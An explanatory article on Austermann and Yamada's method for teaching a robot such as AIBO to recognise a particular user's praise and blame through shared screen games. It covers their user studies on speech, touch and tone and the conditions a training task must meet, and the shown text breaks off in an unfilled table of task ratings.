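# Teaching a robot to recognise a person's praise and blame through a shared training task

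## What is a reward modality, and how can a training task teach it to a robot?

A reward modality is a channel through which a person shows a robot approval or disapproval of what it has just done, such as words, tone of voice, touch, gesture or facial expression. People differ in which channels they use and how they use them. One owner says "good boy" and strokes the robot's head, another says "thank you", and a third keeps quiet when things go well and grumbles when they don't. Before a robot can learn from such behaviour, it has to learn what that particular person means by it.

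Anja Austermann and Seiji Yamada, of the National Institute of Informatics in Tokyo, worked on this problem between 2007 and 2010. In *Learning Reward Modalities for Human-Robot-Interaction in a Cooperative Training Task* (2007), they proposed that the robot and its user first do a shared task whose desired outcome both know. The robot can then make good and bad moves on purpose and record how the user reacts to each. The fullest account is Austermann's doctoral thesis, *Learning to Understand Multimodal Commands and Feedback for Human-Robot Interaction* (2010), which describes the training tasks, three user studies and a learning algorithm.

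### Learning from a human teacher

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from a numerical score. In the usual formulation, at each moment the robot is in some state *s*, takes an action *a*, and receives a numerical reward *R*(*s*, *a*). A policy is a rule that picks an action for every state, and the aim is to find the policy with the highest expected reward. Normally a programmer writes the reward function *R* beforehand, but when a person teaches the robot, the rewards have to come from that person while the robot is acting.

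People give a robot feedback rather than numerical rewards. Feedback is anything a user does to express approval or disapproval of what the robot has just done, and it becomes a reward only once the robot's software has interpreted it. Austermann and Yamada often use "reward" for both, hence the phrase "reward modality", but the distinction is useful because their whole problem is how to interpret feedback as reward.

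Most early systems, several of which Austermann surveys, avoided that step by fixing the feedback in advance. Thomaz and Breazeal had people teach a virtual character called Sophie to bake a cake, giving rewards through an on-screen control that ran from −1 to +1. Ullerstam and Mizukawa taught complex behaviours to AIBO, Sony's dog-shaped robot, using one set phrase for praise, another for blame, and presses on the robot's head or back. Such systems interpret feedback with a lookup table, which is reliable and easy to build, but users have to memorise the accepted signals and their meanings.

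If the designer filled the table with natural expressions instead, he or she would have to foresee how every future owner will talk to the robot, across languages and cultures, and across robots of different shapes and sizes. Austermann thought this hopeless and wanted to shift the effort from the user to the robot, partly because a list of set phrases may be an obstacle for elderly owners. She began with approval and disapproval, the smallest useful vocabulary for teaching, because a person can steer a learning robot with those two signals alone. The drawback is that the robot needs a training phase before it does anything useful, but she judged this acceptable for a household robot that will deal with the same few people for years.

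Researchers still commonly fix the meaning of feedback in advance. Anand and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, let a simulated robot choose whether to ask for approval, corrections, a ranking of two actions or the direction of the user's gaze. This is much more flexible than a button, but the formats are predefined and each has one prescribed interpretation. For example, an action counts as acceptable if its outcome lines up with the average gaze direction. Anand and Saisubramanian also assume that feedback is immediate and accurate. Beierling, Beierling and Vollmer (2025), in *The power of combined modalities in interactive robot learning*, ran a study with human participants on the joint effect of several forms of feedback beyond preferences and numerical scores.

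The one close predecessor was a system Kim and Scassellati built in 2007, which distinguished approval from disapproval by tone of voice and used the result to refine a robot's waving movement. The robot learned by Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that keeps a running estimate of how much reward each action will eventually bring in each state. It is the only system in Austermann's survey that learned to understand the user's feedback; the others had that understanding built in. However, it was limited to tone of voice. Tone is a sensible place to start because earlier research had linked praise with a higher and more variable pitch, so a robot has some basis for interpreting even a stranger's voice. It has no similar basis for interpreting a pat on the back or a private catchphrase.

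### The circularity

To learn a user's signals, the robot needs recordings of that user's reactions, each labelled as praise or blame. The difficult part is getting these labels.

Deb Roy built a system that picked out words from the speech of mothers playing with their infants. It could work out what "ball" meant because a camera recorded a ball when the word was spoken. Praise has no visible object like this. A murmured "hm, nice" is praise because the speaker thinks the last move was good, so the robot has to know whether the move was good to label the murmur. But a robot under instruction normally doesn't know that yet, and needs the feedback to find out.

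A robot could learn how its user praises and scolds from a few samples recorded before the first lesson. Austermann and Yamada reject this approach in *Learning to Understand Expressions of Approval and Disapproval through Game-Based Training Tasks*, a December 2009 book chapter, because their exploratory study found that the feedback people give while interacting with a robot differs from what they would record in advance. Someone could instead listen to recordings of real lessons and label the feedback by hand. This works in a laboratory, but it doesn't help a user who has just brought a new robot home.

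In ordinary teaching, the robot observes what the user does after a move, interprets it as praise or blame, and concludes whether the move was good or bad. Their solution is to give the robot knowledge of the task, so that it already knows whether each move is good or bad. The robot then assumes that the user praises good moves and blames bad ones, and it stores the user's behaviour after each move as an example of praise or blame accordingly. After enough examples, it has a feedback model, which describes the signals this user produces after good moves and after bad ones.

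The robot could have played the training game correctly from the first move, so it learns nothing about the game from the user's feedback. The benefit comes later, when the robot meets a task it does not know and can use the feedback model to turn this user's praise and blame into reward. In 2007, Austermann and Yamada intended the training to serve as a basis for reinforcement learning of more complex tasks.

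The method depends on the assumption that *v* matches *g*, which Austermann calls a heuristic. If a user scolds a good move, the robot wrongly stores the scolding as praise. The assumption is plausible only where the user shares the robot's goal and can see at a glance whether a move serves it, so the task must meet both conditions.

### The procedure, step by step

The robot in the main feedback experiments was an AIBO, about the size of a cat, with touch sensors on its head and back. It sat in front of a large screen that showed a simple game. Three programs ran the session. A task server drew the game and held its rules, a perception server recorded the user, and a robot controller steered the AIBO and linked the other two. One round, as Austermann describes it, goes like this:

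1. The task server rates the possible moves. It contains an evaluation function for this purpose, and it passes the ratings to the robot controller.
2. The controller picks a move. Because it has the ratings, it can pick a good one in order to provoke praise or a bad one in order to provoke blame.
3. The robot points at its choice, and the screen shows the move at the same time, so that the user has the impression of a robot handling the objects in the game. Then it signals that it is waiting for a reaction. In one of the games it does so by wagging its tail and moving its head.
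4. The perception server records what the user says, through a microphone on his or her clothes, and any touch of the sensors.
5. Once five seconds have gone by with no further speech or touch, the robot responds. It does not understand what it has heard, so it gives the response that would suit the expected feedback, the praise or blame it predicted from the rating of its own move. If the user does nothing at all, it waits fifteen seconds and goes on to the next move.
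6. The reaction goes on file with the expected feedback as its label.

Each record contains the symbol POSITIVE or NEGATIVE, a stretch of sound, and a stretch of data from the touch sensors. The software later uses the sound twice, once for the words and once for the tone. The cameras also ran, but the recognition did not use gestures.

A feedback situation runs from the robot's move to its response, and everything the user does in that time counts as one training example. People rarely stop at one word. They may say "no", then "wrong", then "no" again, and perhaps tap the robot as well. A system that treated these as separate events would have to decide which of them mattered, so the robot waits for five seconds of quiet. Austermann chose both waiting times from earlier experiments so that the robot would seldom interrupt someone mid-reaction.

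The timing also separates feedback from instructions. In some of the games, users could tell the robot what to do next, and an instruction mistaken for feedback would spoil the examples of praise and blame. The system therefore treats user input as instruction while the robot is looking at the screen before a move, and as feedback after the move.

In the experiments, the learning took place after the session. While the user played, the system logged every move with its rating, and afterwards it matched the log against the recordings to produce the labelled examples. During the session, the robot therefore used nothing it might have learned about the user, and its apparent understanding came from the task alone.

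Austermann first tried a physical task, in which an AIBO pushed coloured bricks around with a shovel fixed to its front. The task was slow, and people complained about that. A more serious problem is that a robot working unaided with real objects may not notice its own failures. If it tries to fetch the right brick and misses, the user scolds it for being clumsy, but the robot has logged a good move and so records the scolding as praise. A game on a screen avoids this because the program always has the true state of play. Austermann kept the real robot in front of the screen because the way people touch and gesture depends on a robot's size and where its sensors are. People would have behaved differently towards a dog drawn on the screen than they later would towards the real one.

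### A round of "Find Same Images"

In the simplest game, "Find Same Images", the screen shows a sample picture in the centre and a row of six pictures to choose from, and the robot has to pick the one that matches the sample. Ten people, all students or employees at Austermann's institute, played this game and three others with an AIBO. They spoke Japanese to it and could use voice, gesture and touch as they liked.

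Suppose the sample is an umbrella and the matching picture is the fourth in the row. The task server has that position, and the user can see the match. The controller starts with a wrong move. The AIBO points at the second picture, a teapot, a coloured frame appears around it, and the robot wags its tail. The user says "chigau", which means "wrong" and was the reproach most people in the study favoured, and taps the robot on the back. After five quiet seconds, the AIBO responds as if it had understood. The program labels the round NEGATIVE and stores the sound of one short utterance and a brief contact on the back sensor. It does this without recognising the word, and would have used the same label whatever the user had said.

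The AIBO then makes a good move by pointing at the umbrella. The user says something pleased and strokes the robot's head for a second or two. The sound and the long contact on the head sensor are recorded as POSITIVE.

One round of praise and one of blame provide little evidence. After dozens of rounds, though, "chigau" has appeared repeatedly with blame, and long strokes with praise. Some signals appear with both. Users call the robot by its name when they are pleased and when they are cross, so the software can't distinguish praise from blame by the name alone, and only the tone can help.

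Because the robot knows the right answer, it can also set the ratio of praise to blame it receives and change that ratio during the session. If it guessed, it would choose the right picture one time in six and be scolded five times for every time it was praised. In this game, the system increased the share of right choices over time so that the user would believe the teaching was working.

In this task, the controller can still predict praise and blame correctly when the user gives instructions. A user who calls out "further to the right" is directing the AIBO to the umbrella, whose position the controller already has. The user will think the robot obedient and praise it if it moves there, or think it stubborn and scold it if it stays with the teapot. The prediction could be wrong in a game with several routes to the goal, where the robot can make a good move that the user has just told it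 not to make.

### Doing without the hidden operator

Researchers who study how people behave towards robots often need a robot to do things it cannot yet do. A common solution is the Wizard-of-Oz method. A hidden person, the "wizard", watches the scene and controls the robot remotely, while the participant has the impression that the robot understands and reacts by itself. This lets researchers study natural behaviour years before anyone has built a robot with those abilities.

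In their first experiment, which used coloured bricks, Austermann and Yamada relied on a Wizard-of-Oz setup, with a human operator controlling the AIBO throughout. The operator had it make deliberate mistakes: it missed the brick, set off in the wrong direction as though it had misheard, or lay down as though it were lazy. Four male graduate students took part. This setup is fine for a study, but the method was meant for a robot that an owner trains at home, where there would be no operator.

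In a Wizard-of-Oz experiment, a hidden human operator understands the user and picks a response that fits. When the task has a shared goal and obvious moves, the robot can pick a fitting response without understanding the user, because it can predict from the state of the game what the user is about to express and respond accordingly. As long as the prediction is right, the user cannot tell that the robot doesn't understand them.

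There is some evidence that users could not. One of the four tasks with the ten participants was "Dog Training", in which people taught the AIBO spoken commands such as "sit down" while an operator controlled it in the old way. In "Find Same Images" nobody controlled it. Afterwards the participants rated statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 5 (completely agree). Austermann reports that "The robot understood my feedback" averaged 4.73 for the automatic game and 4.19 for the task with the operator. The order was reversed for whether they could teach the robot in a natural way, with 3.82 for the game and 4.36 for the operator task. I would not rely on either gap with ten people and two quite different activities, and teaching a dog-shaped robot to sit may feel more natural than teaching it to match pictures. It is fair to conclude that the lack of an operator did no visible harm to the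 impression of being understood.

A human operator who hears a participant scold the robot for a good move will notice and can make the robot look sorry. The automatic version cannot detect the mismatch, so the robot will thank the user for the scolding and store it as praise. In a later study, in which the robot did thank people for praise and acknowledge their criticism, Austermann found that the predicted feedback almost always matched what users gave, but she gives no figure.

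### From the first paper to the thesis

Austermann and Yamada first presented the idea of the training task in August 2007 at RO-MAN, an IEEE conference on communication between robots and people, on Jeju Island in South Korea. The self-running training task was still a proposal then. They also reported the experiment with the bricks and the hidden operator, which they used to study what happens when users may give feedback only in prescribed ways.

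In 2008, *"Good robot", "bad robot"* analysed how people praised and scolded the AIBO while teaching it easy game tasks, which the designers had chosen so that the training would neither bore nor stress users. *Learning to understand multimodal rewards for human-robot-interaction using Hidden Markov Models* (Austermann and Yamada, 2008) described the algorithm that learns from the recordings by combining statistical models of sound with a mathematical model of Pavlovian conditioning. The 2009 book chapter brought the games and the algorithm together.

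*Users' Interaction with a Pet-Robot and a Humanoid* (Austermann, Yamada and colleagues, 2010), a study with the Honda Research Institute, compared how people treat the dog-shaped AIBO and a humanoid robot. The thesis, dated September 2010, also covers this comparison and extends the training task beyond praise and blame to commands.

The extension shows that the method does not depend on games. The screen shows a simplified living room, and the task server changes something in it that calls for a particular command. For example, when a carpet becomes visibly dirty, the system treats whatever the user says next as a way of saying "clean the carpet", even if it is only a remark about the state of the floor. The scenes contain no text, because text would influence the user's wording. Some commands cannot be taught by demonstration. To learn how a user asks about the battery, for instance, the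 robot has the screen show a battery with a question mark and records the question that follows. It can then report its battery level to elicit praise, or switch on the television instead to elicit a scolding.

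## How do people praise and scold a robot when they are free to choose?

A training task can label any signal, but only if the user produces it. Austermann ran three user studies on what people do when they praise or scold a robot. The first had only four participants, and she treats its results as a rough guide.

### One task under three rules

This pilot study was the experiment with the coloured bricks and the hidden operator. Each participant held a deck of cards that showed which brick to move and which sheet of paper to put it on. He gave the robot instructions and praised or scolded it as it went, under three rules in turn:

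- Under the touch rule, he touched the robot's head sensor as praise and its back sensor as blame.
- Under the recorded rule, he chose any mixture of words, gestures and touch for praise and for blame, recorded his choice before starting, and had to stick to it.
- Under the free rule, he reacted however he liked.

The rule changed after every three successful trials, and the order differed from person to person. In 109 minutes of video, Austermann counted 141 pieces of feedback, 64 of praise and 77 of blame. She classed an action as good if the robot picked up the right brick, delivered it to the right place or recovered from a mistake.

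| Rule | Good actions that drew feedback | Bad actions that drew feedback | Feedback exactly as agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touch | 34.7% | 80.5% | 19 of 44 |
| Recorded | 37.6% | 86.3% | 23 of 48 |
| Free | 47.9% | 96.4% | no agreed signal |

None of the four people kept to the agreed signals throughout. Under the touch rule, they added something to the touch 17 times, mostly words such as "very good!", and replaced it eight times, mostly with words alone. They departed about as often from signals they had picked themselves, with 18 additions and seven replacements.

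A robot with a lookup table would still have received the agreed signal in 36 of the 44 cases under the touch rule and 41 of the 48 under the recorded rule. That is better than the counts in the table suggest, though the extra words could confuse a robot that listens for set phrases. Missing feedback is probably a bigger loss. People did not react to about one bad action in five under the touch rule, compared with about one in 28 under the free rule.

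These percentages are uncertain because each person gave only about a dozen pieces of feedback per rule. Practice may also explain part of the difference, since four people cannot cover the six possible orders of three rules. For a real service robot, the participants rated fixed signals of their own choosing, recorded beforehand, slightly above complete freedom.

Even under the free rule, more than half of the good actions went without praise. Participants always praised the robot for delivering the right brick to the right place, but they differed widely over whether to praise it for approaching the right brick or correcting itself. They scolded almost every bad action, so silence was a fairly strong sign of approval in this task. A designer who wants many examples of praise should therefore let the robot complete the task often, because people may not praise partial progress.

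Under all three rules, people also repeated their last instruction when the operator expected praise or blame, either alongside feedback or instead of it. In the later study with four games, some users expressed blame by repeating the instruction in a stricter tone. A list of set phrases would miss this because the words are the same as in an ordinary command.

### Clumsy, mistaken and lazy robots

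In the pilot study, the AIBO made three kinds of deliberate mistakes: clumsy (missing a brick or its destination), misunderstanding (heading for the wrong brick or destination) and lazy (sitting or lying down, or walking very slowly). The operator balanced them across the trials.

People's behaviour changed most visibly when the robot was lazy. Participants who had agreed to scold it with a touch or a recorded phrase tended to do something else when it lay down instead of doing the task. Austermann suggests they had probably not expected a robot to be lazy. She gives no counts for each kind of mistake, so the size of the effect is unknown.

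There is now better evidence that the kind of mistake a robot makes affects the feedback people give. In *On the Effect of Robot Errors on Human Teaching Dynamics* (2024), Huang, Sheidlower and colleagues showed 62 online participants six short videos of a robot arm making a salad. The arm succeeded in two videos. In the other four, it poured dishwasher pods into the bowl, poured from an empty cup, failed to grip the cup of tomatoes, or spilled onion outside the bowl. For each video, 32 participants chose between a verdict ("good" or "bad") and an instruction such as "move to left". The other 30 typed whatever they wanted.

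People mostly gave verdicts after successes and instructions after errors, and their typed comments were longer after errors. They were also generally more likely to instruct when they thought the arm had done badly. But severity alone does not predict the reaction, because participants rated the dishwasher pod error the worst and still answered it with a plain "bad" more often than they did the other errors. One participant explained that the problem was a missing concept, which is hard to teach with a series of movements.

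This study has its own bias towards instruction, because the screen asked people to "help the robot perform better". Participants also had to give at least one piece of feedback per video, so the study cannot show when they would have kept quiet. But it had many more participants than the pilot study and supports it on the main point.

The robot should therefore make more than one kind of mistake in a training task. If it only picks the wrong object, it will learn how its owner responds to wrong choices and may not recognise the owner's reaction when it dawdles. The later screen tasks included a rather narrow range of mistakes. The robot chose a wrong card or picture, made a poor move or did the wrong chore, and most of these resemble the misunderstanding in the pilot study. Laziness would be easy to add. The robot could lie down when its turn came, and the program could safely predict blame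 because it had planned the lapse. Deliberate clumsiness would also work, because accidental misses are the only ones the program can't detect.

Some reactions to mistakes will still mislead the robot. A few people in the study by Huang and colleagues encouraged the arm after it missed the tomatoes, with remarks like "you'll get it next time". A training program would store that remark as an example of blame.

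### Speech, touch and tone of voice

The study with four games shows more fully what people do when nobody prescribes the signals. It collected about five and a half hours of recordings from ten people. The experimenters told the participants where the AIBO's touch sensors were, and placed a stereo camera in front of them partly to suggest that the system was also learning from gestures. The participants therefore had reason to think that the robot would detect speech, touch and gesture.

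Austermann counted 2,409 signals of praise or blame. Speech made up 78.37% of them, touch 20.92% and gesture 0.71% (17 gestures). People used their other gestures to give the robot instructions. The share of speech varied widely between people, from 52% for one participant to 98% for another.

The way she counted makes touch look less important than it was. She counted every utterance separately, including repetitions, but counted repeated contacts as one touch as long as the hand stayed near the sensor. People gave an average of 3.43 signals per robot action, usually one touch and one to four utterances. If that average held throughout, the 2,409 signals belong to roughly 700 actions, and the 504 touches would be enough to accompany about 70% of them. This is only an estimate, because the average covers just the time when the robot was visibly waiting for feedback. Still, it suggests that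 a robot that ignored touch would miss a signal that often came with the words.

Touch was also fairly easy to interpret. Users stroked the robot with long contacts and hit it with short ones, and many touched it only to praise it.

Their words varied more, with the average participant using 12.3 different expressions for praise and 13.4 for blame. One person used a single phrase for each, while the most varied speaker used 30 for praise and 28 for blame. The less common expressions matter little in practice, though, because a person's favourite expressions accounted for 55.61% of their verbal feedback, and the six most frequent ones for praise or blame covered 88.73%. A robot therefore has a manageable number of expressions to learn, provided training gives it several examples of each.

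The participants varied more in how they praised the robot than in how they scolded it. No expression of praise was among the six most frequent for all ten, and on average each person shared their favourite with only one other. Eight of the ten preferred the same word for blame, "chigau" ("wrong"), and it came second or third for the other two. A lookup table prepared in advance could have recognised much of the scolding by including "chigau", but no single word would have worked as well for praise. Learning from the individual user therefore helps more with praise than with blame, at least among these ten Japanese speakers from one institute. Speakers of another language may not agree so closely on a word for "wrong".

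Tone of voice helps where the words are ambiguous, as with the robot's name or a repeated command. To isolate the effect of tone, Knierim, Mitra and colleagues (2024), in *Prosody as a Teaching Signal for Agent Learning*, limited 14 teachers to the words "yes" and "no". The teachers guided a character around a grid to pick up a nut and take it to a squirrel without hitting a bomb. They believed the character was learning from their voices, but a second participant, who could hear the teacher but did not know the task, was steering it.

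Thirteen of the 14 teachers spoke the two words with significantly different loudness and energy, and "no" was louder. Pitch distinguished the words for only seven. Loudness may therefore be a better clue to blame than the high pitch that earlier researchers had associated with praise, though the teachers were told to speak as if to a two-year-old, which probably exaggerated every difference. Knierim and colleagues also compared loudness with a measure of how good each step was relative to the best available play, and found a significant correlation for only three teachers. A robot could plausibly learn from a raised voice that its owner disapproves, but not how bad the mistake was.

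### A robot dog and a humanoid

People might stroke an AIBO simply because it looks like a dog. To test this, Austermann had 16 employees of the Honda Research Institute in Japan train a robot in the simplified living room on the screen. Six trained the AIBO and ten trained a humanoid 1.20 metres tall. Both robots did the same chores, made similar gestures and used the same synthesised speech, and both were within the user's reach.

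Five of the six people with the AIBO used touch as feedback, but only one of the ten with the humanoid did. Austermann writes in her concluding remarks on the studies that nobody touched the humanoid, which contradicts her own count. She reports no significance test for the difference between the two robots. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a probability of about 0.008 that chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven. This is quite strong evidence for such a small study.

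People also worded their feedback differently for the two robots. Austermann separated personal feedback, such as "thank you", from comments on performance, such as "well done" or "that was wrong", and from explanations, such as "that is not a toy car, it is a ball". Personal feedback made up 52.78% of what people said to the humanoid and 24.83% of what they said to the AIBO (p = 0.026). Comments on performance made up 38.39% and 70.02% respectively (p = 0.016). Explanations were more common with the humanoid, at 11.10% against 3.56%, but the difference was not significant.

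The two significant results are not fully independent, because a person who says "thank you" more often will usually have less need to say "well done". If we also correct for the comparison of three kinds of feedback, the difference in comments on performance is still just significant, but the difference in personal feedback is not. Familiarity could also explain the results, since Honda's employees knew the humanoid better than the AIBO and may have been more comfortable thanking it.

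The robot's shape made no significant difference to commands. People used almost the same number of words per command for both robots, and politeness seemed to depend on the speaker, since most people used polite forms either nearly all the time or never. Feedback, rather than commands, therefore needs relearning when the robot changes. A feedback model trained on an AIBO would give weight to strokes that a humanoid would seldom receive, so owners should train the model with the robot they are going to teach.

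### Designing a task that draws out varied signals

The pilot study suggests leaving all channels open, because people stray from a prescribed one and give less feedback when confined to it. Similar behaviour appears in *REACT*, a newer collection of recordings for which Candon, Georgiou and colleagues (2024) had 72 people play a video game alongside a small humanoid robot and give it feedback by pressing keys. Nobody prompted them to talk, but some did. Their faces also became more expressive at some points in the game than at others, even though the robot learned nothing from their expressions. So people still give feedback in other ways when the official channel is as easy as pressing a key.

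Giving people more ways to give feedback can also improve learning. In the minigolf study by Beierling and colleagues, 15 participants taught a robot arm only by choosing the better of two shots. Another 18 also had other options, such as marking a shot as one to imitate or avoid, changing the speed, or returning to an earlier shot. The second group's robot holed the ball significantly more often, and average user satisfaction was 4.17 out of 5, compared with 3.31 in the first group.

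Participants used the extra options very unevenly. About 94% adjusted the speed or marked a shot for avoidance at least once, but only a quarter demonstrated a stroke by moving the arm themselves. This result does not transfer directly to praise and blame, because the extra controls gave the robot new information, such as the right speed, whereas a pat on the head that accompanies "good boy" mostly repeats the same message. Recording both the touch and the words lets the robot recognise approval even when the user gives only one.

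Other recent work supports the idea that different channels suit different messages. In *MOMO* (2026), a framework for teaching and adjusting robot skills, users push the arm for precise local corrections, speak for broader changes such as avoiding an obstacle, and check the planned path on a screen. This division is a design choice, not a finding about what people prefer. *PrioriTouch* (2025) tested preferences with a robot arm resting against participants' arms or abdomens. Ten of the 11 participants preferred to describe how the contact should change rather than set its magnitude, and describing it took less mental effort.

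Much of this research does not examine what people do spontaneously. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) covers six kinds of feedback, including ratings, corrections and descriptions, but software generated all of them from an expert model. Researchers can use such data to test how well an algorithm combines several kinds of feedback, but not to learn which kinds an owner will choose. Austermann's small studies are therefore still useful here despite their age.

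The task also has to be quick. In the pilot study, people spent most of their time watching the AIBO walk, and the four participants gave about 1.3 pieces of feedback a minute. The study with four games recorded about seven signals a minute when repetitions were counted separately, but only about two a minute when feedback was counted once per robot action, using the same rough estimate of 700 actions. The screen games therefore produced labelled examples perhaps 60% faster. This matters because the pilot study yielded only about 35 pieces of feedback per person, too few to include several examples of each of a dozen ways to praise and a dozen ways to scold.

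Finally, people need a reason to praise the robot. Two of the four pilot participants said that in real life they would not want to reward a robot for just doing its job, especially a simple chore. Austermann thought this might explain why good actions drew so much less feedback than bad ones, and she presented the later tasks as teaching. People who see no point in thanking a robot for fetching a brick may still encourage it when they are teaching it.

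The teachers in the study by Knierim and colleagues, who also thought they were training a learner, said "yes" significantly more often than "no" overall. This fits Austermann's explanation but does not confirm it, because a character that takes mostly good steps will get "yes" more often even from a teacher who comments on good and bad steps equally often. A better measure is the percentage of good actions and the percentage of bad actions that receive feedback, as in the pilot study. Austermann does not report those percentages for the later tasks, so it remains unclear how much the teaching story made people more willing to praise.

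## What goal and sub-goals must the task have?

In the training task that Austermann and Yamada proposed in 2007, the user and the robot both know the intended outcome. In her thesis, Austermann also requires them to agree on which moves are desirable, because the program labels each move separately and people who agree on how a game should end can still disagree about whether a move helped.

### The agreement condition

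Write *s* for the state of the task and *a* for the robot's move. The program's evaluation function gives the move a score *g*(*s*, *a*), which is positive for a good move and negative for a bad one. The user also has an opinion of the move, which we can write as a second score, *v*(*s*, *a*). The program stores the reaction as praise if *g* is positive and as blame if *g* is negative, whereas the user praises if *v* is positive and scolds if *v* is negative. The labels are therefore correct if

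sign *v*(*s*, *a*) = sign *g*(*s*, *a*) for every move that the robot uses.

The condition does not require the two scores to match in size, so it does no harm if the user treats a mistake as minor and the program scores it as severe. It also applies only to the moves the robot makes during training, so if a designer is unsure how users will judge a move, the robot can avoid it.

The program calculates the score *g* from its stored goal and its own record of the state and the move. The user's opinion depends on the goal they have in mind, what they saw, and how well they can work out the consequences. The task therefore needs a goal known to both the user and the robot, moves that the user can judge at once, and a state that the robot cannot misread.

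The goal should stay in view during the task, because users may forget it even if a designer explains it beforehand. In the pilot study with the coloured bricks, participants memorised a card that showed where a brick belonged and then put the card away to keep their hands free. If they forgot the card or gave a wrong instruction, they were supposed to tell the experimenter, who would put the bricks back. An owner at home has no experimenter to help. "Find Same Images" keeps the goal in view with its sample picture.

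Users also have to judge moves quickly. The robot makes its next move after fifteen seconds without a reaction, so a user who is still working out what the last move achieved may give no feedback. Austermann and Yamada therefore chose games simple enough for young children.

### When a good move disobeys the user

Austermann thinks designers can choose the task fairly freely if users only praise and scold, as long as both the user and the robot know its goal. The choice is more complicated if users also give instructions, because they then judge a move partly by whether the robot obeyed.

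The difficulty comes from sub-goals, the intermediate states on the way to the goal. Suppose the red stone belongs on the yellow field and the blue stone on the green field. The robot can place either stone first. The user says "put the red stone on the yellow field", which the robot does not understand. It has four possible moves:

| Robot's move | Program's label | User's likely reaction |
|---|---|---|
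| Red stone to yellow field | Praise | Praise |
| Red stone to green field | Blame | Blame |
| Blue stone to green field | Praise | Blame |
| Blue stone to yellow field | Blame | Blame |

In the third row, the robot has done half the job and the user says "no, the red one!" The program stores that "no" as an example of praise.

A simple model shows the conflict. Let *p* be +1 if the move brings the goal nearer and −1 if it does not. Let *c* be +1 if the move complies with the user's last instruction and −1 if it does not. The program's *g* depends only on progress, so *g* = *p*. The user cares about both, so *v* = *p* + *wc*, where *w* is the weight he or she gives to obedience. For the blue stone, *g* = 1 and *v* = 1 − *w*. The signs agree only if *w* is less than 1, meaning the user cares more about progress than about obedience. A user who is trying to teach a robot to follow instructions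 may well care at least as much about obedience.

The errors add up quickly. Suppose the user always scolds disobedience and the robot picks at random among the moves that would help. With *k* stones still to place, it picks the one the user asked for with probability 1/*k*. In a task with two stones, it would collect an average of half a false label in two good moves, so a quarter of its examples of praise would be scoldings. With four stones and four fields, the average is 3/4 + 2/3 + 1/2 + 0, or about 1.9 false labels in four good moves, which is nearly half. Examples of blame are labelled correctly unless the user asks for a wrong move and the robot happens to make it.

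Users can make the conflict worse by giving more detailed instructions. Austermann found that when the robot did not respond properly to "Put the red stone on the yellow field", participants in the pilot study typically switched to instructions like "go forward. stop. pick up the red stone". A robot can walk to a stone in many ways, so one that does not understand "forward" or "stop" will often disobey the last instruction even while it is heading for the right stone. The user then feels even less understood and has more reason to break the instructions down further.

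It is unclear how often people would do this unprompted, because Austermann had told participants in writing to help a robot that did not know its next step "by giving more detailed instruction or repeating your instruction". That guidance also weakens her separate finding that people tended to repeat their instructions when she expected praise or blame. Huang and colleagues later found that people give more detailed feedback on specific parts of a robot's movement when it makes errors. This makes the pattern plausible, although their participants were watching videos, not dealing with a robot that had ignored an instruction. A designer should allow for it anyway, because the owner of a newly bought robot that understands nothing will often have reason to do it.

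### Atomic tasks and total orders

Austermann solves this by allowing instructions only in two kinds of task. One is an atomic task, which has no sub-goals because a single move completes it. In the other, the goal fixes the complete order of the sub-goals, so only one can come next at any point.

Both remove the conflict in the same way. Suppose the two stones must form a tower with the red one at the bottom. The robot cannot usefully start with the blue stone, so a user who understands the task will ask for the red one. The move that makes progress is now also the one the user asked for, so *c* = *p* and *v* = (1 + *w*)*p*. However much the user cares about obedience, *v* has the same sign as *g*.

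However, the total order must also be clear to the user. Suppose a user says "put the ball in the box" without noticing that the lid is closed. The robot goes to open the lid, which is the only correct next step, and the user scolds it for ignoring the ball. Austermann's wording covers this case, because she requires the order to follow from knowing the goal. If users cannot work out the order from the goal, the screen has to show them the next step.

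A total order also does not specify how the robot gets from one sub-goal to the next. In the pilot study's brick task, the robot had to fetch a brick before delivering it, which is a total order, but "go forward" and "stop" are instructions about the route. A user may also object to the robot's pace. Either the program would have to rate every visible step between sub-goals, or the designer would have to remove those steps.

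The robot's deliberate mistakes can also cause a problem by leaving it with more than one correct next step where the order was fixed before. If a robot that is making tea knocks over the cup on purpose, it can then make progress by either picking up the cup or boiling the water. The designer can avoid this by starting a new scene after each mistake.

An atomic task is therefore the safer choice. "Find Same Images" is atomic with respect to feedback, because each round ends with one choice. While the user may still call out directions, a green frame marks the picture that the AIBO is looking at. When the robot chooses, the frame turns red and the other candidates disappear, so the user knows which decision to judge.

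None of the tasks that combined instructions with an automatic robot relied on a total order of several sub-goals. Austermann's argument for total orders is sound under the conditions above, but she did not test it.

### Four tasks on two dimensions

Austermann and Yamada classified the four tasks in their main feedback study by how easily the user can judge a move and whether the user may give instructions:

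| Task | Judging a move | Instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Find Same Images | Easy | Allowed |
| Dog Training | Easy | Allowed |
| Pairs | Easy | Not allowed |
| Connect Four | Difficult | Not allowed |

They left out the combination of difficult moves and free instructions because users' behaviour would be too hard to predict. For example, a user who may give instructions in a strategy game might tell the robot to play in the left-hand column. If the robot plays a stronger move elsewhere, the user might scold it. The user may have misjudged the move, or may have seen that it was good and objected to the disobedience. In either case the robot would store a false label, and the reason for the scolding would not be clear from the recording.

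This was a reasonable choice for collecting clean examples, but it limits what the study can show. Only one task was difficult, so the effect of some other feature of that game could be mistaken for an effect of difficulty. In the two games that did not allow instructions, participants were also only asked not to give them. No participant in the pilot study had kept fully to the prescribed feedback, and Austermann does not report how often people gave instructions in those two games.

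### Connect Four

In Connect Four, two players take turns dropping stones into the columns of an upright grid, and the first to line up four of their colour wins. The AIBO played against a computer opponent by pointing at a column. Participants were to praise its good moves and scold its bad ones so that it would learn to win.

A program can rate every legal move in this game, but a casual player often cannot. For example, the robot might pass up a chance to get three in a row because it must stop the opponent from building two threats at once. The program rates this move as good, but the user may see only the missed chance. Many other moves are neither clearly good nor clearly bad. *g* may then be slightly positive while *v* is close to zero, and the user has no clear praise or blame to give.

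The participants' feedback was sparse and tentative. Austermann gives the examples "amari yokunai" ("not really good"), "ii kana?" ("is this good?") and "ii deshou" ("good, isn't it"). Some of the feedback was wrong, although she does not say how much. When someone's favourite expression of praise or blame differed between tasks, Connect Four was typically the task where it differed.

The participants' average ratings of the four tasks, where 5 again means full agreement, were:

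| Statement | Find Same Images | Pairs | Connect Four | Dog Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
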